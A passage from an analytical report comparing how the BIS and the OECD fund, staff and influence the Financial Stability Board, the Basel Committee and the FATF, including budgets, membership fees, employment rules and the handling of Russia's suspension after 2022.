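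This probably follows from the Committee's legal position. The FSB is an association, so it has to produce accounts even though the BIS pays its bills, whereas the Basel Committee can remain one of many activities in the BIS's budget. A BIS figure for the Committee's costs might also be incomplete, because the home authorities of its secondees may pay some of them.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Basel Committee costs more than the FSB, or whether its funding has kept pace with its work. The BIS could expand or shrink the secretariat without the change appearing in a published budget. The members would presumably notice, since many of their governors oversee both the Committee and the BIS, but banks and the public would have little information about the change.

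### What the FATF pays the OECD

The OECD employs people for the FATF, rents out space and pays suppliers, but the FATF's members provide the money under its 2019 mandate.

The OECD also charges the FATF for overhead, which covers shared services such as personnel administration and accounting. In its annual report for 2023–24, the FATF put this charge at €944,000 for fiscal 2024, or 6.6% of a budget of about €14.3 million. The charge excludes office rent, which falls under operating costs.

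| Budget item (€ thousand) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff | 9,845 | 10,452 | 11,364 |
| Travel | 1,318 | 1,044 | 1,086 |
| Operating costs, including office rent | 993 | 724 | 840 |
| OECD overhead charge | 980 | 944 | 956 |
| Meetings, translation and interpretation | 431 | 541 | 527 |
| IT | 591 | 628 | 672 |
| Sum of the items | 14,158 | 14,333 | 15,445 |
| Total as published | 14,077 | 14,332 | – |

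The budget items add up to more than the published totals, by €81,002 in 2023 and €999 in 2024. The FATF does not explain either gap, and the figures come from a short budget table rather than audited accounts. Both gaps are too small to affect the comparison with the FSB.

The 2025 figures are second-hand. They come from Gómez Muñoz's *GAFI Reporte anual 2024-2025*, a summary written for Mexico's institute of public accountants of the FATF's next annual report. Staff costs rise moderately and little else changes, which fits the earlier pattern well enough to make the figures plausible.

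The overhead charge has barely changed with the size of the secretariat. Between fiscal 2023 and 2024 it fell by nearly 4%, although the budget grew. The following year the reported number of staff rose from 68 to 86, while the charge rose by just over 1%. Gómez Muñoz calls it a fixed charge, which would explain this. A fixed charge favours a growing body, because each new employee adds little or nothing to it. The OECD has to cover the cost of any extra administrative work until the two sides agree a new price.

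Even when members pay for a body, its budget may go through the host's procedures. The International Forum on TOSSD, which has ties to the OECD, maintains a framework for measuring development finance. According to its *Budget and Work Plan for 2025 and 2026* (2024), the Forum's governing body was to approve a budget summary for inclusion in the OECD's Programme of Work and Budget. The FATF's mandate has no such step and gives its plenary the power to approve the budget, though the OECD may still need to record the money in its own accounts.

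### How FATF members divide the bill

The FATF's members split their assessed contributions using a method borrowed from the OECD. Every member country pays the same base fee, and these fees together make up a fixed percentage of total contributions. Countries split the rest mainly according to the size of their economies.

For a country *i*, the calculation is:

contribution = (*b* × *C*) / *n* + (1 − *b*) × *C* × *s*

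Here *C* is the total that countries must raise, and *n* is the number of countries. The base fees raise a fraction *b* of the total, and *s* is country *i*'s share of the remainder under the OECD scale. The mandate does not give the value of *b*.

Suppose 40 countries have to raise €10 million and base fees provide 20% of it. Each country pays a base fee of €50,000. A small economy with a 1% share of the remaining €8 million owes another €80,000, for a total of €130,000. A large economy with a 20% share owes another €1.6 million, for a total of €1.65 million. The large economy's share is 20 times the small one's, but it pays only about 13 times as much.

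Members pay a base fee because some costs do not depend on the size of a member's economy. A small country has the same right to attend the plenary as a large one, and the secretariat has to do considerable work to prepare a review of its laws. But a high base fee would be hard on small members, while a low one would make the budget depend more on a few large economies. The FATF's plenary sets what each member pays by consensus, so in principle any member can hold up an agreement.

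The two regional organisations in the FATF, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council, also pay membership fees. The FATF reported that voluntary contributions made up 34% of its budget, which would be about €4.9 million in fiscal 2024. That leaves about €9.5 million in fees from the 40 members, an average of roughly €236,000 each.

### Cost per head

Dividing each body's recorded cost by its staff suggests that the FSB is by far the more expensive secretariat.

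| | FSB, year to March 2026 | FATF, fiscal 2024 | FATF, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recorded cost | CHF 15.2 million | €14.3 million | €15.4 million |
| Number of staff | 38.0 | 68 | 86 |
| Total cost per head | CHF 400,000 | €211,000 | €180,000 |
| Staff cost per head | CHF 363,000 | €154,000 | €132,000 |

The franc is worth slightly more than the euro, so the gap is a little wider than the difference between these numbers. It widens further after adjusting for free services, because the FATF's budget includes rent, overhead and IT, most of which the FSB gets free from the BIS. Without the operating costs, overhead charge and IT, the FATF's figure for 2024 falls to about €177,000 per head.

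The remaining difference is not a fair measure of efficiency, partly because the two bodies count staff differently. The FSB averages its staff numbers over the year and records a cost for secondees even when their home institution pays them. The FATF's 68 people include eight on secondment or loan from member jurisdictions, and its budget may not cover their salaries. Leaving them out raises its 2024 cost per head to about €239,000. The FSB's count leaves out its graduate trainees, although its expenses include them. Adding their 1.4 full-time posts lowers its cost per head to CHF 386,000.

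The mix of jobs probably matters more. The BIS's own departments handle the FSB's personnel administration and accounts, so the FSB's 38 staff are likely to be mostly policy specialists on Basel salaries. The FATF classed 51 of its 68 staff as policy staff. The FSB also had an unusual expense in the latest year, reimbursed US income tax, which came to CHF 42,000 per head.

The FATF's fall from €211,000 to €180,000 should be treated with similar caution. The secretariat grew by a quarter, which would normally raise the salary bill by about as much, yet staff costs rose by only 9%. Many of the new people may have arrived late in the year or come on loan, or the two totals may cover different groups.

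### Why the FSB has no membership fee

In its 2012 report to the Los Cabos summit, the FSB ruled out a membership fee only "at this stage" and did not explicitly say why.

The same report gives part of an answer, arguing that a multi-year agreement would give both the FSB and the BIS continuity and make planning easier. The BIS had already paid for the secretariat for years, so the members did not yet need a fee. Keeping the same funding while the legal form changed also fitted the FSB's gradual approach.

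A fee would also have been awkward to design. The FSB has 70 member institutions, and several countries are represented by a finance ministry, a central bank and a market regulator. An equal split of the latest year's costs among the 25 jurisdictions would come to about CHF 608,000 each, but the institutions in each country would have to decide who paid. Charging each institution equally would mean a fee of about CHF 217,000, and a country with three members would pay three times as much as a country with one. The Basel Committee is also a member and has no money of its own, so the BIS would presumably have paid the Committee's fee.

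The report allowed the members to reconsider a fee when the first service agreement expired, and the revised charter gave the new budget committee the task of looking for ways to raise money independently of the BIS. These provisions suggest that at least some members saw a risk in depending on one payer, but no fee has been introduced.

### One payer or many

Because the FSB has a single payer, no government can threaten to withhold money over a recommendation it dislikes, no member can fall behind on payments, and none has reason to claim a bigger say because it pays more. When Russian authorities agreed not to take part in FSB meetings, the FSB lost no funding, because the money did not come from them.

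The FATF is more exposed to a break with a member. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but still lists it among its members. When a body funded by fees excludes a member, it has to decide whether that member still owes its contribution and who would make up the difference. Losing one of the largest economies would be much worse, because in the example of the €10 million budget, the country with a 20% share provides about a sixth of all the money.

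The BIS has a stronger financial hold over the FSB than the OECD has over the FATF. The BIS could withdraw nearly all of the FSB's money once the agreement between them allowed it, and the FSB would then need new contributors immediately. The OECD does not fund the FATF secretariat, so it would not save that cost by ending the arrangement, and no single FATF member can cut off the whole FATF budget by leaving.

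The BIS has little reason to use that power. Ending its support would cut its operating costs by about 3% and anger central banks that are both its shareholders and members of the FSB. The danger is greater for finance ministries and market regulators, which have seats in the FSB but no shares in the BIS. If they wanted the FSB to take on expensive work that central bankers thought unnecessary, they would have to persuade the BIS Board to pay for it or find the money elsewhere.

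### The price of free services

Because the BIS provides its services free, the FSB doesn't have to negotiate over rent and IT support, but it is harder to see what independence from the BIS would cost. The FATF's operating costs, OECD overhead charge and IT came to about €2.3 million in fiscal 2024, or €34,000 per staff member. As a rough guide, services for the FSB's 38 staff would cost about €1.3 million a year at that rate.

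A second estimate, of about CHF 2.9 million, assumes that these services cost the FSB 19% of its other spending, as they do the FATF. Neither estimate is reliable, because prices in Basel differ from those in Paris and some of the FATF's spending in these categories may have no equivalent at the FSB. But both suggest that the hidden subsidy is much smaller than the CHF 14.9 million the BIS pays openly. The FSB could manage if the BIS started charging for desks and computers, but it would find it much harder to replace its salary budget.

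The advantage of a stated price is that the FATF's members can ask what they get for €944,000, compare it with another host's offer, or buy a service elsewhere. But the price may differ from the real cost. The OECD could be subsidising the FATF with its own members' money or charging more than the services cost, and you can't tell which from a single budget line. Most of the FATF's countries also belong to the OECD, so they could end up paying twice or simply paying through a different account.

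### Core funding and project money

The FATF's voluntary contributions show a weakness of relying on members for money. Governments often find it easier to pay for a project that serves their own priorities than to accept a higher permanent fee. The secretariat can then do work it could not otherwise afford, but it cannot freely move the money to a more urgent task. It also struggles to offer permanent jobs when a third of its income may not be renewed the next year.

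FATF ministers recognised this in April 2024 and agreed to increase core funding, the regular money not tied to a project, while still welcoming voluntary contributions. T. Raja Kumar of Singapore, then the FATF's President, conceded in its annual report that this was "not front-page news", but he expected it to give professional staff job security and allow better planning. The report also presented the FATF as good value, comparing its budget, given as $15 million, with those of four other organisations, including the OECD and Interpol, each of which had at least $122 million.

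The FSB has this problem to a lesser degree. Its five-year framework with the BIS covers general operations, and only a small part of its support comes from members that lend staff. This is probably the strongest practical argument for a rich host. A secretariat that reviews its funders' rules needs people who can stay for several years and write unwelcome findings, which is easier when no government pays for their particular post.

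The FATF's budget grew by almost 8% in fiscal 2025, after the ministers' decision, according to figures Gómez Muñoz reports. He does not separate fees from voluntary contributions, so it is unclear how much of the increase was core funding.

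## Who employs the staff and who instructs them

The BIS employs nearly everyone who works for the FSB, and the OECD employs most of the FATF's staff. Neither host has the final say over who leads the secretariat it hosts or what that secretariat works on. An economist at the FSB can have a BIS salary and pension and an office in the BIS building, while working for a Secretary General who answers to the FSB's Chair and plenary.

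### Choosing the head of the secretariat

The FSB's plenary appoints its Secretary General. Under the FSB's Articles of Association, as amended in June 2025 (Financial Stability Board, 2025), a proposal passes if members have had a proper opportunity to object and none has objected. The BIS has a seat in the plenary, so it could object to a candidate, but so could any other member.

The BIS has a more specific role at the Basel Committee, where one of its senior representatives sits on the panel that recommends a Secretary General to the Chair. The panel's other members come from the Committee or its oversight group, and the Chair makes the selection. The term is typically three years and can be extended. The Secretary General and the Chair then select the deputies together, and the Committee's charter gives the BIS no part in that choice.

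In March 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) announced that its next Secretary General would be Ben Gully, a senior official at Canada's bank supervisor. The members already knew him, because he represented the supervisor on the Committee and co-chaired one of its four main groups. His predecessor retired at the end of March and Gully started on 14 August, so a deputy ran the secretariat for four and a half months.

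The FATF's plenary appoints its Executive Secretary on the President's proposal. Violaine Clerc, who took up the post on 1 June 2022, also came from the membership. Hearst reports in *French woman Violaine Clerc takes over as FATF’s new Executive Secretary* that she had worked at France's central bank and financial supervisor and been a senior member of the country's delegation to the FATF. Members may well prefer people whose work they have seen, but such a person has long ties to one national authority.

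The OECD advertises the FATF's other posts and runs them through its own selection process. The OECD's *Deputy Executive Secretary* notice set an application deadline of 31 August 2024 and scheduled written tests or recorded interviews for late September and panel interviews for early November. A President who wanted a new deputy quickly would have had to wait more than two months after the deadline for the panel interviews.

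### Who holds the contracts

The FSB does not directly employ anyone in its secretariat. Staff sign contracts with the BIS, on its employment terms and salary structure. The secretariat had an average of 38.0 staff in the year to March 2026. According to PwC, the BIS paid for 36.8 of them and the other 1.2 were secondees. A year earlier the average was 40.0, including 2.5 from other organisations.

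Those numbers understate how much the FSB depends on its members for staff. Most of its staff come from member authorities and institutions, even though they now hold BIS contracts. Someone might leave a finance ministry, spend a few years in Basel and then go back. The accounts don't show how many staff have a right to return to their old employers, which would be a better measure of their ties to those employers.

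Most of the Basel Committee's professional staff are on secondment from its members, but neither its charter nor its governance page gives a headcount. It is also unclear whether they stay on their home authority's payroll or sign a temporary contract with the BIS.

In mid-2024, 8 of the FATF's 68 staff (12%) were on loan, compared with 3% at the FSB. The staff included 26 nationalities, according to the FATF's *Annual Report 2023-2024*. An earlier annual report gave a total of 71 staff, including those on loan, according to AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*. It is unclear how many of the 86 staff reported for 2024–25 were on loan.

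The rest of the FATF's staff work under OECD rules. The OECD's *Policy Analysts* notice, which closed in January 2026, lists the FATF as the "directorate", the OECD's word for one of its departments. Applicants need at least three years' experience and in-depth knowledge of the FATF's work, so the secretariat mostly hires people who are already trained. Analysts get a 24-month contract, renewable up to 36 months, so the secretariat may lose them within three years.

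### Two lines of command at the FATF

Under the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), the President instructs the Executive Secretary and the staff, but must follow any directions from the plenary.

The Executive Secretary also answers to the host. According to an OECD job notice for the post, probably from the search that led to Clerc's appointment, the holder is responsible to the FATF's plenary for delivering the work plan but "accountable to the OECD" for managing the staff and the money allocated to the FATF, including voluntary contributions. The holder must also make sure the secretariat follows the OECD's staff regulations, work closely with the OECD Secretary-General's office, and take charge of any risks assigned to the post in the OECD's risk register.

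These duties usually don't conflict, because one concerns what the staff do and the other how the organisation treats them. For example, the President can ask for three more analysts to work on a country review. The Executive Secretary can move analysts from other projects, but can't pay them above the OECD scale or hire outsiders without following the OECD's procedures. The mandate has no rule for resolving a conflict between the two duties. On administrative matters the OECD would probably prevail, since an Executive Secretary who ignored its staff rules would break the terms of their own employment.

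The staff also tend to outlast the person who instructs them. The President serves for two years and cannot be reappointed. The latest President, Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom, began in July 2026. The job notice for the Executive Secretary offers three years with the possibility of renewal, so anyone who completes that term works for at least two Presidents. A new President will depend on the secretariat to explain the plenary's earlier decisions, which gives the staff some influence over the President.

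The lines of authority are simpler in Basel. The FSB's Secretary General reports to the Chair and, under Article 5 of the Articles, owes a duty "entirely to the FSB and to no other authorities or institutions". The Secretary General therefore cannot take orders from the BIS, despite having a BIS contract. The clause doesn't mention the other staff, though they work under the Secretary General. It also doesn't cover the Chair, who may keep a job at a member institution.

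The Basel Committee's Secretary General also reports to the Chair, but the charter has no similar clause on loyalty. Under the charter, members are to promote global financial stability and not solely national interests, but it does not state the secretariat's own duty. This omission matters a little more because the Secretary General can chair meetings in the Chair's absence and takes over the Chair's functions if the post falls vacant.

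### Leaving a post

The founding texts make clear who appoints the head of each secretariat, but not who can dismiss them. The plenary or Chair that made the appointment could presumably withdraw its support, but the employer would still have to end the contract under its own rules. A dismissal therefore needs some cooperation between the hosted body and the host. It is usually easier to let a fixed term run out.

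An FSB economist who lost their job could go to the BIS Administrative Tribunal, which, under the Swiss Federal Council's agreement with the BIS, also hears pension disputes and claims from former staff. The claim would be against the BIS, even if an FSB manager had judged the economist's work and asked for the dismissal. The BIS therefore has good reason to insist that the FSB follow BIS procedures.

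The OECD has its own administrative tribunal for disputes with its officials. A secondee who remains employed by their home institution would normally have to take a dispute over that job to the institution, and perhaps to a court in its country.

| | FSB | Basel Committee | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the head | Plenary | Chair, advised by a panel that includes the BIS | Plenary, on the President's proposal |
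| Whose contracts and pay scale | BIS, except for secondees | BIS provides the secretariat; terms for secondees unclear | OECD, except for some staff on loan |
| Who directs the head | Chair | Chair | President |
| Who can dismiss the head | Not specified; BIS would have to end the contract | Not specified | Not specified; OECD would have to end the contract |
| Where staff take disputes | BIS tribunal | BIS tribunal, for BIS employees | OECD tribunal, for OECD employees |

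Losing a BIS job can also mean leaving Switzerland. Non-Swiss staff are exempt from Swiss immigration limits only while they work for the bank. When staff on expatriate contracts leave, the BIS pays to move them home, subject to conditions. Non-Swiss staff are also outside Switzerland's state pension and unemployment insurance, so they rely on the bank's own schemes.

### Tax-free pay

A host can offer salaries free of local income tax, which helps a small secretariat compete for specialists. FATF policy analysts in Paris start at €6,852 a month, exempt from French income tax. The Deputy Executive Secretary's pay started at €12,109 a month, also exempt. Analysts at the FATF's training institute in Busan, South Korea, are exempt from Korean income tax.

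BIS salaries are tax-free in Switzerland too, but Swiss citizens get the exemption only if the BIS taxes them internally. Switzerland may also take the salary into account when it calculates the tax on a person's other income. Pensions are taxable. The exemption applies to what the BIS pays, so it probably doesn't cover a salary paid by a secondee's home employer.

The cost of refunding US income tax to the FSB staff who owe it rose from CHF 453,000 in the year to March 2025 to CHF 1.603 million the following year.

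Most of that jump disappears once tax on pensions is included. The BIS also sets money aside for the estimated tax that these employees will owe on their future pension payments. Changes in that estimate added CHF 349,000 to the FSB's expenses in the first year and reduced them by CHF 703,000 in the second. The combined cost therefore rose by 12%, from about CHF 802,000 to about CHF 900,000.

The refunds still make an American more expensive than a colleague on the same salary. A secretariat funded by fixed membership fees might hesitate to hire one. The FSB has less reason to hesitate because the BIS pays, but the cost counts towards the budget the FSB and the BIS agree on.

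### Nationality rules

The OECD normally hires only nationals of its member countries. The International Energy Agency, an autonomous body within the OECD, applies the same rule, and its *Staff categories* page notes that hosted bodies may have exemptions. The FATF needs an exemption because 11 of its 38 member countries and territories, including China, India and Brazil, are outside the OECD.

The exemption doesn't seem to cover every job. Posts for policy analysts and for the two heads of the secretariat were open to nationals of any FATF member country. But the junior FATF post in the OECD's *Young Associate 2026-28* notice was open only to nationals of OECD countries, so a graduate from India can't apply, even though India helps pay for the secretariat.

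This seems inconsistent with the statement in the FATF's 2023–24 annual report that candidates from any member country can compete in all FATF recruitment. The junior post may belong to an OECD-wide programme whose rules the FATF accepted. The exclusion is small, but it affects the people who might later fill the senior posts.

Host rules can also give some staff a higher status than others. Under the Swiss agreement, the BIS's General Manager decides which senior officials receive the privileges of diplomats, with the consent of the Swiss foreign ministry. A Secretary General on a BIS contract would presumably need the General Manager to grant that status.

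### Buildings, computers and files

The BIS controls and polices its own premises, which house the secretariats of the Basel Committee and the FSB. It can therefore keep out a member of either body, as it has done with the Russian central bank, which is still on the Basel Committee's list of members.

A hosted body can meet elsewhere if its host denies it access to the building. The FSB's plenary met in Madrid in June 2025 and can also meet online. The FATF held its February 2026 plenary in Mexico City (FATF, 2026). Its mandate requires any country that hosts a meeting to be able to help all members attend. But the secretariat stays at the host, along with its papers and computers.

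The BIS provides the FSB's IT, and the Basel Committee's website is part of the BIS's own. Under their founding texts, the Basel and FATF secretariats maintain their bodies' records, so secretariat staff decide what to file and circulate. This does not give them control of the servers, and a host's technicians may be able to open files that its managers have no right to see.

The Swiss agreement protects the BIS's messages in transit as well as its buildings and files. The BIS may use codes and send sealed bags with the same status as diplomatic bags, and nobody may censor its official correspondence. Representatives of its member central banks can carry papers to and from BIS meetings without risk of a search, but the agreement doesn't extend this protection to a finance ministry official carrying the same papers.

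Switzerland can still take precautions to protect its own security, though it must contact the BIS as soon as it can to agree on how to protect the bank's interests. The BIS's agreement with Sweden goes further on emergencies by letting the authorities assume consent to enter if there is a fire and they can't reach anyone in time.

These rules keep outsiders out, but they don't stop the host from reading a hosted body's files. This is a bigger problem at the BIS than at the OECD because the BIS also invests in financial markets. Supervisors sometimes share information about particular banks, and a trader could profit from it. The BIS would need strict internal barriers between its dealing rooms and the secretariats, but the headquarters agreement doesn't require any.

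The FATF regards confidential deliberations as essential to reaching consensus, because governments have to be able to change position without embarrassment. The OECD's protection should cover the FATF's papers in Paris, but the protection of files at its institute in Busan depends on whatever Korea has agreed to.

### Secondees and independence

Secondees probably give member governments more influence over a secretariat than employment contracts give the host. A government has a direct interest in how a review describes its laws or how a new standard would affect its banks. The BIS and the OECD have no national laws for these bodies to review, and most drafting decisions have little effect on them.

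When an official on loan from a finance ministry helps write a critical report about that ministry's country, the official's next promotion may depend on people who will read it. This can affect the wording even if nobody applies pressure. An analyst on an OECD contract may also worry about renewal, but the OECD has little reason to care whether the report is harsh.

Governments expect their secondees to come back. As the FATF points out, returning staff bring home skills that help their governments fight financial crime. The secretariat also gains people who know how the rules work in practice. A body staffed only by career officials in Basel or Paris might write standards that supervisors find unworkable.

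Any one secondee also has limited influence. Secondees come from countries with different interests, and every other delegation can read a draft and object if it is too favourable to someone. A host's influence would be harder to balance in this way because almost all the staff have the same employer. Host contracts would be a greater threat than secondments if the FSB ever considered leaving the BIS. About 97% of the people preparing the options would have BIS contracts, and their pensions and right to live in Switzerland might depend on the decision.

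But such questions are rare, while reviews and standards are everyday work. The Basel Committee is the most exposed of the three to divided loyalties, since most of its professional staff are on loan and its charter sets them no duty of loyalty. The OECD's *Staff Regulations, Rules and Instructions Applicable to Officials of the Organisation* (2025) at least has a chapter on independence, though this may not bind people who are still employed by an institution at home.

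A secretariat could easily reduce some of the risk by keeping secondees off reviews of their own countries and publishing each one's home institution. The FSB already names the organisations that lend it staff in its accounts. The Basel Committee could do the same, and could impose on all its staff the kind of undivided duty that the FSB imposes on its Secretary General.

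## Where the host can influence decisions

Members decide by consensus what goes into a Basel, FSB or FATF standard, so a proposal passes only if nobody maintains an objection. A host cannot force much through, but it can affect the result if it holds a seat, approves the budget, controls the meeting rooms or employs the people who write the drafts. The BIS has more of these means of influence than the OECD. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BIS also suspended the Russian central bank from its meetings and services, which in practice excluded a member of the Basel Committee.

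### Who decides what

| | Basel Committee | FSB | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Committee, with oversight group endorsing major decisions | Plenary | Plenary |
| Work programme | Committee, within the oversight group's general direction | Plenary | Plenary |
| Budget | BIS provides the secretariat | Plenary approves; BIS Board agrees to the money | Plenary |
| Membership | Oversight group, on the Committee's recommendation | Plenary | Plenary |
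| Chair or President | Oversight group | Plenary | Plenary |
| Reports to | Governors and heads of supervision | G20 | FATF ministers |
| Host's formal place | Not a member | BIS is a member | OECD is an observer |

The Basel Committee's oversight group, the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, consists of the heads of the Committee's member institutions. A central bank's deputy governor might agree to a standard in the Committee, and the bank's governor would then endorse it in the oversight group. The BIS Board has no part in this process, although some governors sit on both the Board and the oversight group.

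The FSB's plenary decides without voting. It met four times in the year to March 2026, twice online. G20 leaders endorsed the FSB's charter and receive its reports, but the FSB does not need their approval for its standards. The FATF's ministers meet every two years to set its strategic direction. They leave standards, membership and country reviews to officials, who hold at least three plenaries a year.

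### The host's seat

Pablo Hernández de Cos, the BIS's General Manager, holds one of the 70 plenary seats, excluding the Chair's, that the FSB listed in March 2026. He could block a decision, as could any other member, including the South African treasury.

Central bankers as a group have a much larger presence, with 31 of the 70 seats, or 44%. National central banks, monetary authorities and the European Central Bank hold 27 of these. Three more belong to committees with secretariats at the BIS, each of which was chaired by a central bank governor, and the last is the BIS's own. Finance ministries and the European Commission have 22 seats, regulators outside the central banks have 11, and other international organisations and standard-setters have the remaining six.

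The OECD also has a seat at the FSB, so it has a larger formal role there than at the FATF, which it hosts. As an FATF observer, it can attend open plenary sessions but needs the President's invitation to attend closed ones. Under the FATF's mandate, observers commit to endorsing its Recommendations, and the plenary periodically reviews their eligibility. In principle, the FATF could end the OECD's observer status while still using the OECD's offices.

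At the Basel Committee, the BIS helps recommend a Secretary General but otherwise has no formal part in decisions.

### Money, research and shared people

Hernández de Cos also sits on the FSB's budget committee, whose task is to find money to supplement what the BIS provides. The BIS therefore takes part when members discuss how the FSB could depend on it less.

According to the FSB's *Members of Standing Committee on Budget and Resources*, seven of the committee's 12 members come from central banks and the BIS, including the chair, Martin Schlegel of the Swiss National Bank. The other five come from finance ministries, including a Russian official who does not currently take part. No securities regulator has a seat. The committee's makeup may help explain why the FSB still has no membership fee, but finance ministries' reluctance to pay for something they get free might also explain it.

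The BIS Board could put pressure on the FSB without ending its agreement with it, by refusing a larger budget, and it wouldn't have to comment on the project the money was for. The latest accounts show no sign of this. The FSB's recorded costs fell by CHF 431,000 in the year to March 2026, but CHF 345,000 of that was because other organisations lent it fewer people. The BIS's own contribution fell by only 0.6%.

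Some people hold overlapping posts in the host, the bodies it hosts and their members. Hernández de Cos chaired the Basel Committee from 2019 to 2024, while he was Governor of the Bank of Spain. Fabio Panetta, Governor of the Bank of Italy, became Chair of the BIS Board in May 2026 (BIS, 2026). Two months earlier, the FSB had listed him twice in its plenary, for Italy and as chair of the BIS-hosted committee on payment systems. It may be impossible to tell whether a position Panetta takes is the host's or a member's.

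The BIS also has far more researchers than a small secretariat could employ. A BIS organisation chart shows the Basel Committee and FSB secretariats alongside the bank's own departments for economic analysis, financial stability policy and statistics. On the chart, Bruno Tissot heads both statistics and research support and the Irving Fisher Committee, a group for central bank statisticians. Secretariat staff can easily ask these colleagues for data or a model, and delegates from a small country may struggle to check the results.

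The host's influence continues after the members adopt a standard. The Basel Committee and the BIS jointly run the Financial Stability Institute, which helps supervisors around the world put the rules into practice. Through the Institute, the BIS helps shape how these supervisors understand the rules, and many of them come from countries with no seat on the Committee.

Sharing a building probably influences decisions too, though the effect is harder to trace. Staff who eat lunch with central bank economists every day may come to see a problem as a central bank would. The FATF secretariat works among economists and policy analysts at the OECD, but much of its subject is criminal law and policing, and experts from member governments carry out its country reviews.

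### How much room consensus leaves

An example shows how a drafter can influence a decision that needs everyone's consent. Suppose the minimum capital ratio is 8%, and three members would prefer 10%, 11% and 13%. Each accepts any new figure that is at least as close to its preferred figure as 8% is. The member that prefers 10% therefore accepts anything from 8% to 12%, the member that prefers 11% accepts up to 14%, and the member that prefers 13% accepts up to 18%.

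All three therefore accept any figure between 8% and 12%. A secretariat that prefers 12% can put that in the draft and may get it, while a more cautious one may get 9%. If one member wants to stay at 8%, no increase can pass, so the drafter cannot influence the figure.

Real drafters have less freedom, because members can propose their own figures and experts from member institutions do much of the technical work in the Basel Committee's working groups. But the example suggests that a host is most likely to influence technical details on which no delegation has strong views. It is likely to have much less influence in a public dispute between governments.

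The no-objection rule in the Financial Stability Board's Articles of Association gives the drafter a little more influence, because a ministry that is too busy to read a paper in effect agrees to it.

### Russia at the OECD and the FATF

Russia's invasion in February 2022 forced both hosts and all three hosted bodies to decide whether to keep working with Russian officials.

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, the OECD Council formally ended the process for Russia's application to join, which it had postponed in 2014. It also asked the Secretary-General to close the Moscow office and accept no new agreements for Russian voluntary contributions, according to OECD (2022). On 8 March the Council suspended Russia and Belarus from OECD bodies, according to a further statement, OECD (2022).

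That decision did not remove Russia from the FATF, whose own plenary controls its membership. In a June 2022 statement, the FATF barred Russia from leadership and advisory roles, from supplying experts for country reviews, and from decisions on standards, reviews, governance and membership. The FATF added restrictions in October, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*, and suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023.

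The June restrictions probably made the suspension possible. The FATF decides by consensus, so a member that takes part in membership decisions can block its own suspension, but Russia no longer took part in them. It is unclear how the FATF adopted the earlier restrictions without Russia blocking them, since its mandate has no procedure for suspending a member.

The FATF also gave its own reasons for the suspension, which FATF (2024) reproduces. They include reports of arms trading with countries under United Nations sanctions, malicious cyber activity from Russia, and a gross violation of the members' commitment to cooperate. Russia must still pay what it owes the FATF and apply the standards, and it keeps its rights in the FATF-style regional body for Eurasia. The suspension still stood in June 2026, according to FATF (2026).

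The FATF's suspension came almost a year after the OECD's, which suggests that the host could not simply extend its decision to the hosted body. The OECD may still have had some influence. Most FATF countries belong to the OECD, so many of the same governments probably argued for similar measures in both places.

A dispute over the FATF's blacklist, the stricter of its two lists of countries with serious gaps, is better evidence. Ukraine asked the FATF to add Russia, but the plenary declined in June 2023. Ukraine's Ministry of Finance disagreed with the decision but acknowledged that consensus was difficult to reach.

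Russia reportedly lobbied FATF members before that meeting. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *FATF did not blacklist Russia* (2023), which cites Bloomberg, Russia threatened to cancel defence and energy agreements with India and other countries if they did not help prevent its financial isolation.

The FATF considered blacklisting Russia again in October 2024. Adding Russia would have needed the consent of all 40 members, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia*. China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among those that refused, according to a Reuters report cited by AML Intelligence. One of Reuters' sources said the proposal was postponed so that members could gather more evidence.

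None of those four countries belongs to the OECD, so governments with no vote in the OECD Council could stop a measure in the FATF. This is strong evidence that the FATF's members controlled this decision. Two years later the blacklist still contained only Iran, North Korea and Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

In February 2025, Elisa de Anda, then the FATF's President, gave a more procedural explanation, saying that the suspension was "different than any process of greylisting or blacklisting" (AML Intelligence, 2025). A member can be suspended for how it treats other members, whereas a listing is supposed to depend on weaknesses in a country's financial controls. In this account too, the members decided and the OECD had no visible part.

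### Russia at the BIS, the Basel Committee and the FSB

In March 2022, the BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to all its services, meetings and other activities. A spokesperson said the BIS was following international sanctions as applicable, according to Reuters' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). The National Bank of Ukraine had asked for the suspension, according to its *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank’s Access to BIS Services*.

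This decision directly affected the Basel Committee, where the Russian central bank is Russia's only representative. The note about the bank in the Committee's membership list cites only the BIS suspension, not any decision by the Committee or its oversight group.

The BIS therefore did within weeks what might have taken the Committee's members much longer. Under its charter, the Committee decides by consensus and recommends changes in membership to the oversight group. The central banks of China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa have seats. They might have agreed to exclude Russia, since their governments did not stop the FATF from suspending it, but the BIS did not have to wait for their agreement.

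Even so, the BIS was probably not pursuing an aim of its own. It cited government sanctions, and many of its owners are central banks from the countries that imposed them. Those governments took the initiative, and the BIS put it into effect at the Basel Committee through its control over access. A future body could face the same problem if its host had to follow sanctions that some of the body's members rejected.

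The BIS had suspended Russia's central bank, but the FSB needed a different solution because Russia's finance ministry also sits in the FSB and is not a member of the BIS. According to the FSB, Russian authorities "have agreed not to participate in FSB meetings at present". The agreement avoided a decision on membership that Russia or another country could have blocked. It is unclear who proposed the arrangement or how much choice Russia had.

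The FSB's list of plenary members for March 2026 still has three Russian officials, one from the finance ministry and two from the central bank.

### When members have no say in the host

FATF members outside the OECD, such as China, India and South Africa, have no vote in the OECD Council. They therefore have no direct say in the staff rules, pay scales and security policies that apply to a secretariat they help to pay for. Poland and Chile, which belong to the OECD, can vote on these matters even though neither has its own seat in the FATF.

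People from countries outside the OECD have still held senior posts in the FATF. T. Raja Kumar of Singapore, which is not an OECD member, was its President until 2024. In June 2026 the plenary chose Vivek Aggarwal of India, also a non-member, as Vice-President for the following year, to assist the President and stand in when necessary. These appointments, and the vote over Russia's listing, suggest that OECD membership matters for the terms of employment and office services but not for policy decisions.

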